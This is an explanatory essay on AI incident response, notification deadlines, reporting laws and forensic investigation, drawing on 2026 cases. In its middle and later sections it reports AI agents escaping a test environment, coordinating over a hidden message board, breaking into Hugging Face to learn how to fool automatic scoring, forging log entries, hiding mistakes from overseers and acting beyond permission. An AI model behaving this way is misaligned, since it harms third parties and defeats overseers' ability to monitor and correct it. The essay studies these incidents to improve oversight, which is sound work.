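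Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, said that in the first exercise the agency learned whom to contact at the companies and the companies learned whom to contact in the government, as reported in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA also used the exercise to develop its AI playbook of January 2025. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

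These gains are modest but believable. However, CISA has since lost a third of its staff, so some of the people who made contacts in Reston have probably left. The exercise also concerned an attack, so In-Q-Tel's own hour-long role-play, which has no intruder, is a useful complement. In it, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos just as officials are relying on the tool to judge a video with grave international consequences.

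### Do guides and exercises work?

There is little evidence that guidance and exercises improve responses to real incidents. CISA's press release quotes ten companies praising the June exercise, but several of them sell AI security, and all commented within a day, before a real incident could have shown whether the exercise helped. The Japanese institute illustrates the benefits of its approach with made-up cases, and In-Q-Tel's presentation reports no results from organisations that adopted its guide. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, since victims of the Morris worm lost a lot of time not knowing whom to tell. The size of that benefit is still a matter of opinion, as is which kind of preparation provides most of it.

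Real incidents are a slow way to find out whether exercises help. Suppose that 100 firms do an exercise, another 100 do not, and each firm has a 10% chance of a serious AI incident in the following year. Each group would have about ten incidents. One might take ten minutes to contain and another three days, for reasons unconnected with training, so even a large benefit could be hard to detect. If firms chose whether to take part, the careful ones would probably volunteer, and their carefulness would make the exercise look more effective than it was.

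A researcher could instead assign the training at random, stage the same harmless incident at all 200 firms a few months later, and time how long each took to stop it. This would provide 200 results instead of 20. It would still measure performance in a drill, but a drill is much closer to an emergency than a questionnaire is.

Staged incidents are also better than discussions at finding equipment that doesn't work. When an OpenAI agent reached the internet in September 2026, the training run should have stopped automatically but did not. In a discussion, participants would have accepted that the run stops automatically without testing it. Setting off the alarm on a harmless test run might have exposed the fault.

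The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and separate hands-on drills in which staff search logs, test containment and recovery procedures, and measure their response times. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told Security Magazine that one of the first things he does in a client's exercise is take away email and Teams, which can make even a discussion less comfortable. Saul wants machine-learning engineers to take part, which would at least let them meet the responders before an emergency.

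Drills can interrupt service to customers or damage a live system, and staff who have sat through several may mistake a real alarm for another drill. A hospital cannot switch off a diagnostic tool in the middle of a shift for a drill. It makes sense to settle who may stop a system through discussion first, then rehearse on a test copy, and move to the live system only when a failure there would be tolerable.

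The importer could run a useful drill in an afternoon. The owner would ask the bookkeeper to cut off the AI agent's access to the bank, time how long that takes, and have the staff match invoices by hand until closing. The drill might reveal that only a former employee knew the password, which is better to discover before a real incident.

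## Who must be told, and how quickly

Once the importer has cut off its agent, the owner has to decide whom to tell and how soon. The vendor and the model's developer have to make the same decisions, probably with more legal advice. In 2026 several AI developers took weeks to notify the organisations affected by their models, and the reporting laws would have done little to make them act sooner.

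### Four moments in an incident

An incident has four dates that are easy to confuse: when it happened, when somebody detected it, when the victims and authorities heard about it, and when the public did. Suppose the importer's agent makes its first payment at six on Friday evening and the bookkeeper notices at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The bookkeeper phones the bank and emails the vendor, whose staff read the email on Tuesday and confirm by Thursday that the agent was at fault. They warn other customers the following week and publish an account a month later.

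How quickly an incident is detected depends mostly on monitoring. Once it is detected, how soon the company notifies others depends on how fast it investigates and how much it fears the consequences. Publication can reasonably come last, because a flaw may still need repair.

A legal deadline usually starts at detection, since nobody can report what they don't know about, but the moment of detection isn't always clear. If a vendor has 72 hours to report, and its staff read an email about a fault on Tuesday and confirm the fault on Thursday, the report is due on Friday counting from the email or Sunday counting from the confirmation. The later start avoids some false alarms, but it also gives companies a reason to investigate slowly.

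### The delays of 2026

The table gives these dates for four cases, with the time since the previous date in brackets.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False tip to Philadelphia police** (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days) | 9 October (2 days) |
| **Visa forms sent to the State Department** (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Late September (four months or more after the first) | 8 October (one to two weeks) | 9 October (1 day) |
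| **Breach of an Australian Medicare portal** (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (29 days) | 24 September (14 days) |
| **Intrusions at three companies** (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | About 18 September (around four months after the event) |

An Anthropic model made up the Philadelphia tip, about an unsolved murder, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police department's website flagged the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find out about the tip and nine more to notify the police. Nine days is a long time to notify one police department, but faster reporting alone could not have helped much. If a detective had followed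 up the tip in July and questioned an innocent person, even a notice sent within an hour of detection would have come two months too late.

Slow detection also lets a failure repeat. The first visa application was submitted in May, and if Anthropic had spotted it then, it could have prevented the 19 that followed in August. The details became public through a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic's own report, published late on 9 October, covered the Philadelphia tip but did not go into detail about the other government agencies.

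The Australian case is the best documented, because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence in Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours later, began to validate the flaw on the Monday, and confirmed it on the Tuesday.

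The news did not reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator until 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The government revealed the breach to the public two days later, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

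OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response. A two-line warning in August would have been enough for Services Australia to start work. Instead, a flaw OpenAI knew about stayed in a government website for at least another month, where anyone else might have found it.

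The Australian side lost time too, though much less. The developer could have telephoned, though a company in California can hardly be expected to know which office in Canberra handles such reports. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier that month. Governments could make reporting easier by publishing a contact that staff monitor day and night.

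Google's case shows why a lack of disclosures is poor evidence of a clean record. Sabin (2026) wrote in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, until September, Google was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. But its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test that the outside firm Irregular ran. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, the test was apparently misconfigured and Gemini reportedly retrieved no data.

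Google confirmed only after the Wall Street Journal approached it that Gemini had guessed its way into three real companies' websites. The company said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and stopped each time, so this was not "misalignment" (Bot Mutiny, *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites*, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. That would fit a discovery in late July, but the paper doesn't give a starting date.

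Google's distinction may be useful to researchers, but it is a weak reason for silence. If a model gets into a company's website, the company needs to change its passwords whether the model was misaligned or confused. Other developers also had reason to want to know, since Irregular was involved in similar incidents with models from Meta and OpenAI.

### What the laws require

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta, so US rules come mainly from states. The European Union has its own rules.

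| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
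| **EU AI Act** | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay; the code of practice adds limits of 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

California's definition has four parts. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after somebody gains access to a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth part requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

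None of the four cases clearly meets the definition that the three states share. Nobody died or was injured, and it would be a stretch to describe a visa form as deception of Anthropic. Fischer and Presta likewise conclude that no incident of this kind has yet clearly met the definition. California's duty might not cover the Philadelphia case at all, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

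If the laws had covered all four cases, Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police, sent nine days after detection, would have met California's deadline but missed a 72-hour deadline by six days. OpenAI's notice in the Australian case, sent 29 days after detection, would have missed both. A 72-hour rule would have moved the Philadelphia notice from day 81 to day 75 and the Australian one from day 83 to day 57. That would have been a real improvement for Services Australia, but in both cases nearly all of the delay would still have come before the developer noticed the incident.

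The deadlines also concern notice to a government, which may not be the victim. In California, companies report to the Office of Emergency Services or, in the most urgent cases, to a suitable authority such as the police. In New York, they will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither arrangement guarantees that a police department in Philadelphia or an agency in Canberra will be told. Data breach laws require companies to tell the people affected, but they apply to personal data, which most of the reported AI intrusions did not expose. A duty to warn the owner of an affected system directly would fill this gap, and it would have applied to all four cases.

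California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for the largest developers. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California exempts individual reports from its public records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow, the first summary may be nearly empty, and readers could mistake that for good news. The state must also give the public a way to report these incidents. The furniture importer could use it, but 31 mistaken payments would fall far below the threshold.

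### The EU inquiry into OpenAI's report

The European definition of a serious incident has caused the first big dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

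- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in at a platform for sharing AI models arguably does none of these things. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also includes them. It calls for an initial report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the remaining harms. But signing the code is voluntary, and a court might decide that it cannot widen the Act's definition.

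The Commission's reading is better policy. If a developer's duty to report begins only after a death or a power cut, the report will come too late to prevent that first harm. But the word "breach" needs a lower limit, or the office will receive a report every time an agent opens a page it shouldn't. The legislators could have avoided much of this trouble by naming unauthorised access to another organisation's systems as a trigger for reporting.

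The inquiry may also affect whether companies report incidents. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that OpenAI reported an incident it may have had no duty to report, and is now under investigation. A company that had kept quiet would be in trouble only if someone found out. But if any report were enough to satisfy the office, companies would have reason to send only a vague paragraph. The office could address both problems by being lenient about early, incomplete reports and fining only companies that refuse to complete them. The code allows this in principle, since it calls for updates after the initial report.

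The Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, after the break-in, so OpenAI could argue that a fine should not cover events in July. That argument would be weaker for anything it told the office after that date.

### The White House order

On 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, responded to the visa applications by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair any harm, and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent similar incidents. They told Anthropic to be fully open with the victims and the public, and to provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed. The statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, describes this process as "not optional".

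It is unclear what makes the government's demand compulsory. The statement did not mention a penalty or explain how the government would enforce the demand. It also did not define "incident" or say when "immediately" begins. The state laws are narrow, but a company can read them and work out whether it has broken them.

Demanding immediate public disclosure could do harm. If OpenAI had announced the Australian breach on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, it would have told everyone about a flaw that the agency had not yet confirmed or repaired. The documents released in November show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Some of that worry was probably about headlines, but security was a good reason for a short delay. A better rule would require an immediate warning to the victim and the government, followed by publication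 once the victim has had time to make repairs.

Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary whose job is to build the reporting system, was still discussing standard procedures with AI companies in mid-November. Until he finishes, companies have a White House demand but no definition or common form.

### Protection for companies that report

In November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. Officials reportedly felt that the older enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information.

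The account calls for caution because it gives inconsistent dates for the meeting. It also describes AI companies reporting their own incidents, whereas EconoTimes described a discussion about banks, energy companies and emergency services reporting attacks. Either way, each agency would have to decide whether to follow the task force's advice. A company would also want to know whether an incident it reports in the eleventh month is still protected in the thirteenth.

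The argument for protecting reports, as with threat information, is that legal risk makes companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a frank report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would like to establish.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in legal fees and lost business, and that getting caught hiding it costs $10 million. On cost alone, reporting is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Protection that halves the cost of reporting would lower that threshold to 10%, as would doubling the cost of getting caught. Adding California's maximum penalty of $1 million to the cost of getting caught would lower it only from 20% to about 18%.

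Protection and punishment differ in their effect on detection, even though they look interchangeable. A company can report only what it has found, and heavy penalties may discourage it from looking. OpenAI discovered the Australian breach by going back through old records that nobody had required it to check. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip more than two months after the event. If searches like these mainly lead to subpoenas, a less conscientious developer will stop searching, and under most of the laws its reporting period will never start.

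The argument against limiting regulatory liability is that AI companies already face little legal risk. The main US law against computer intrusion requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is difficult when a model acts by itself. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other systems. Limiting regulatory liability would remove part of the remaining risk. It could also let a company report a serious failure and then treat the matter as closed, while the victim pays for the repairs.

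State officials do not have to follow the task force's advice. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records on the Hugging Face incident and wrote that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to Dempsey in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena on 20 August, and California's followed on 30 September. These investigations preserve some accountability, but they make the federal offer less attractive to developers, because a sensible lawyer would warn them that a candid report to the federal government could reach a state prosecutor.

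American aviation has dealt with some of these problems since 1976 by letting pilots report safety concerns to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator for an unintentional violation, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme works partly because NASA cannot punish pilots. Companies have less reason to trust the Super Intelligence Force, because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take them to court.

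A similar rule for AI could protect a company that finds an incident itself, warns the victim at once and reports it within a few days. It would not protect a company that had known for a month, or that disclosed the incident only after the victim or a newspaper called. Anthropic might have earned some protection for the Philadelphia tip if it had acted about a week sooner, but OpenAI would have earned none for its handling of the Australian breach. As with threat information, the protection should leave victims free to sue.

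### Near-misses and voluntary reports

If a human approval step had blocked the importer's 31 payments, none of these laws would require anyone to report the near-miss. The dental supplier, which uses the same agent without an approval step, would still benefit from hearing about it.

Hoefer reports that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. The US guidance of October 2026 takes a step in this direction, with voluntary channels through which developers can tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about near-misses. Britain has promised to look at near-misses too. They are in some ways a better place to start than incidents, because there is no victim to compensate, so the public loses very little by protecting the company.

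The difficulty with reporting near-misses is their volume. Dempsey cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models misbehaved, and there are presumably even more near-misses. If one developer recorded 20,000 a year and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time. Most of that time would be spent on near-identical events. It would be more useful for developers to send regular counts, along with the number of tasks their agents performed, and to write full reports only on new or especially dangerous kinds of failure. A 72-hour deadline would make sense for a near-miss only if someone else might soon suffer the same failure without a safeguard to stop it.

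OpenAI has begun to disclose some incidents that no law requires it to report. On 16 September 2026 it released a framework for reporting misalignment. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as a way for users to report such behaviour. Alongside the framework, the company disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. Agents had made up data, hidden mistakes from the people in charge or moved files onto the public internet without permission. OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders can examine.

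The disclosures are welcome, particularly since a company has little to gain commercially from announcing that its agents invent data. But OpenAI decides what to publish, so the six incidents are weak evidence of how often such things happen. Focusing on misalignment could also leave out important cases. Google used that word to explain why it had not disclosed the intrusions at three companies. A framework based first on whether an agent had exceeded its limits, with the cause considered later, would be harder to avoid.

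The timing shows how voluntary openness and a duty to victims can conflict. When OpenAI published its six incidents, the Australian public still knew nothing about the Medicare breach. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier, and the agency had confirmed the flaw only the day before, so there was a fair case for leaving the breach out of that day's announcement. The case for waiting four weeks to send that email was much weaker. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and a deadline for telling the owner of a breached system would be an obvious provision to include.

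## Investigating the cause

A developer can stop an agent, warn the victims and meet every deadline without knowing why the agent acted as it did. Responders can often stop an incident within hours by cutting off a login, but explaining it may take months, and the explanation may lie in the model's training or in a manager's decision. The two jobs also conflict, because responders want to wipe damaged machines and resume work, while investigators want everything left as it was.

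At the furniture importer, the evidence could disappear in two days. The bookkeeper revokes the agent's login on Monday, and the payments stop. On Tuesday the vendor moves all its customers to a newer model. On Wednesday a consultant tests the agent and it behaves perfectly, but because it now runs on the newer model, the test doesn't show how it behaved over the weekend.

### What an investigation needs

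Investigators need the record of the original event that responders should have kept, including the agent's reasoning and any safeguards that someone had switched off. They also need a working copy of the exact model to run the task again. One rerun is rarely enough, and by the rule of three, they may need about 600 runs to see a fault that appears once in 200 attempts.

Logs don't record why an engineer ignored an alert, so investigators also have to talk to staff. Investigators need to be free to publish their findings so that other developers can learn from the incident.

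Companies have to keep logs long enough for somebody to look for them. Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI took 54 to notice the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. If the companies had deleted their logs after 30 days, both cases would probably have stayed hidden. A 90-day limit would have preserved the logs for those two cases but not for the first of the visa applications, which Anthropic missed for four months or more. A year seems a reasonable minimum.

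Limited storage is a weak reason to delete logs. If one agent's log runs to 5 million tokens, at about four bytes each, 1,300 such logs take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Copies of whole machines take far more space, and logs pose a privacy risk for as long as they are kept.

Searching old logs can also uncover incidents, as it did in three of Anthropic's four cases. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, nine days after the OpenAI disclosure about Hugging Face that prompted the search.

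### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models working as agents in an internal cybersecurity test left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
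| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| **5 July** | After an outage, responders find an internal system compromised, take it offline and preserve its storage |
| **7 July** | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| **11–13 July** | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
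| **17 July** | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| **19 July** | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| **20 July** | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. One team saw agents using a message board in May, and responders saw it again in June, but the leaders of incident response did not know about it in early July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

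The two companies found the cause of the break-in by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files it had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its own inquiry had also turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. If either company had hurriedly wiped its records, the evidence would have been much harder to match.

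OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection and told the public the next day. It was far slower to disclose the Medicare breach a few weeks later. The first disclosure was probably faster partly because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit.

### Who investigated

OpenAI led the inquiry into its own conduct. CrowdStrike, a security company, was among the experts hired to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, and it helped validate the main findings and suggest improvements. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers, partly because this can keep the investigators' work out of court. This is normal legal practice, but it does not replace a review that the public can read and the company's lawyers do not control.

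Hugging Face, the victim, investigated the attack itself. It contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, and it counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forlini (2026) compares the companies' accounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face published first, on 29 July, and included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report is almost all text and leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

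A victim's account is a valuable check because the developer has no control over it. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems, and it had no record of their reasoning. (The EU's AI Office, to which OpenAI also disclosed the incident, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes, has a separate inquiry.)

OpenAI's recovery work made some of the evidence harder to use. On 19 and 20 July, its staff reinstalled compromised machines, deleted accounts that the agents had created and began to rebuild whole systems. These are sensible ways to remove an intruder, but reinstalling a machine erases anything that nobody has copied. OpenAI also encrypted the main model involved and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. This protected people from the model but prevented outside investigators from running it. Keeping a copy on a few computers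 with no network connection might have provided that protection while still letting investigators run the model.

### The study by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

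OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the first signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the evidence dated from the last week of that period. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or planned repairs, and they did not see the company's report before it came out.

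The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the study had more than 100. METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

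The study would have been much worse if the investigators had taken only the planned two days. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 records of individual agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. To test how complete the records were, the investigators took a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in the records. OpenAI ran a bigger check and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the activity.

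OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of records, and the investigators repeated the test. They linked 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would have included at most one of them only about 4% of the time. The new set was therefore nearly complete, at least for the agents' main message board. Future investigators should run this check before drawing conclusions, because a company can choose unrepresentative records without meaning to.

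### What the study added

The study found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although the test should have kept them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' likely motive. According to early accounts, they wanted to steal the test answers. METR found that they could already produce the answers they needed, and that most wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60% seemed to have this as their main motive, and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records. These percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

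The right fix depends on the agents' motive. They were worried about a check on their methods that OpenAI was not running. Hiding the answers better might have removed much of the temptation if the agents had wanted the answers. Given their actual worry, a developer that wants to prevent a repeat has to look at what it tells agents about scoring and why it sets them impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

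The investigators also found that at least 96 of about 1,300 records used as evidence contained false entries, which the agents had created while trying out ways to mislead the scoring system. These were small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed subtler forgeries. A developer can reduce this risk by sending a second copy of the logs to a system that the agents cannot reach.

### The investigators' own doubts

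The three investigators had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data. Another described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have caught one. A second analysis by an unrelated model would have been a useful safeguard. OpenAI might have refused to send confidential records to a competitor, but it could have run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers.

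The records also lacked exact times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. In tests, half of their estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Some activity was missing, and METR could not rule out that agents had altered the message records before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. Still, without AI help, the investigators could not have covered this much material in the time they had.

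### Can such a study be independent?

Critics of the arrangement object that OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study its models but not its management. The company could limit the period, refuse questions and cut the text. It could also decline to invite the outsiders back, which gives them a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks.

METR accepts part of this, though its investigators stand by their conclusions. They write that they knew developers might be less willing to invite outsiders in future after a difficult experience, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

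Their behaviour supports them to some extent, since they told OpenAI that its first records were incomplete and published the figures that showed it. OpenAI also deserves credit for inviting them back twice when it could have stopped after two days. The study is good evidence on the questions it covers, but it provides no reassurance on the others, especially why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

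The terms of outside reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses part of the company's August report, states that Anthropic could veto publication altogether, though it did not remove anything. The same month, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

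METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR was entitled to say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is encouraging that Anthropic let this disagreement appear, but a company may be less open in an inquiry into a break-in for which the victim could sue.

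### Root causes

A study can describe what agents did and thought without explaining why the developer's training produced such agents. In late July, before its investigation began, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

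METR wants such inquiries to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes.

Investigators might also run an ablation test, which means removing part of the training data to see what difference it makes. Suppose they suspect that a set of exercises in teamwork taught the agents to help one another break rules. They train one copy of the model with the exercises and one without, then give both the same tempting task 1,000 times. If the first copy breaks the rules in 80 runs and the second in 10, the exercises are probably part of the cause. However, training a large model twice is very expensive, and a smaller copy may not behave the same way.

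METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one. The August study was a narrower inquiry of this kind. Its terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, so outsiders have not tested OpenAI's explanation of the root cause in the way they tested its account of events.

Some causes also lie outside the model. If on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June, the same agents might never have reached Hugging Face. Investigators would miss this if they examined only the training data. They still need to examine that data, because correcting staff decisions alone would leave a badly trained model in use.

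### Reports without investigations

In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) argues that the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could report an incident on time and reinstall the affected machines the same day, which could erase evidence of the cause.

Other rules offer some protection for evidence. US courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, and the state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked it to preserve its records. But a company that expects no lawsuit has no such duty, and the most useful logs may be gone by the time an official writes. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of the largest developers, but an auditor who arrives ten months after an incident will depend on whatever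 records the developer chose to keep.

A duty to preserve evidence would take less work to meet than a duty to investigate. The law could require a developer to copy the logs, the settings and the exact version of the model as soon as it detects a serious incident, before rebuilding anything, unless the delay would put people in danger. It could also require the developer to keep the copies for a year under tight security, since someone could steal a preserved model. The law should also cover serious near-misses, because their records are just as easy to lose.

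### A public investigator

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a standing body that investigates the causes of civil aircraft accidents and major accidents on railways, roads and water. Congress made it fully independent of the transport department in the 1970s. The board can investigate without being invited, demand documents and testimony, inspect property and examine wreckage. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes charge of them.

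The NTSB depends on manufacturers' knowledge, as any AI investigator would depend on that of developers. It lets airlines and manufacturers send technical staff to help establish the facts, but keeps out their lawyers and insurers. Companies can propose conclusions, but the board writes its own. It normally protects trade secrets, but can publish one when public safety requires it, after hearing the company's objections. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company had the final say over what stayed secret.

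The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and does not decide who is legally liable. People suing for damages cannot use its final reports as evidence, although they can use facts that its investigators collected. The board can recommend changes but cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. An engineer therefore has less to fear from admitting a mistake to the NTSB than to a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer.

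An AI board with these powers could have chosen its own dates for the Hugging Face inquiry and asked about 27 June. But the comparison with aviation is imperfect, because a plane crash is hard to hide, whereas Google's intrusions at three companies stayed out of public view for about four months. An AI board would need a reporting law broad enough to ensure that it learned of such incidents. Airliners also carry recorders built to common standards, while AI developers decide for themselves what to log.

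The NTSB also hands its lead role to the FBI if a crash appears to be a deliberate crime. Hugging Face had good reason to treat its break-in as a crime, but no person had ordered it. An AI board would need a rule for who leads in such cases, or the criminal and safety investigators could spend the first week disputing who should have the logs.

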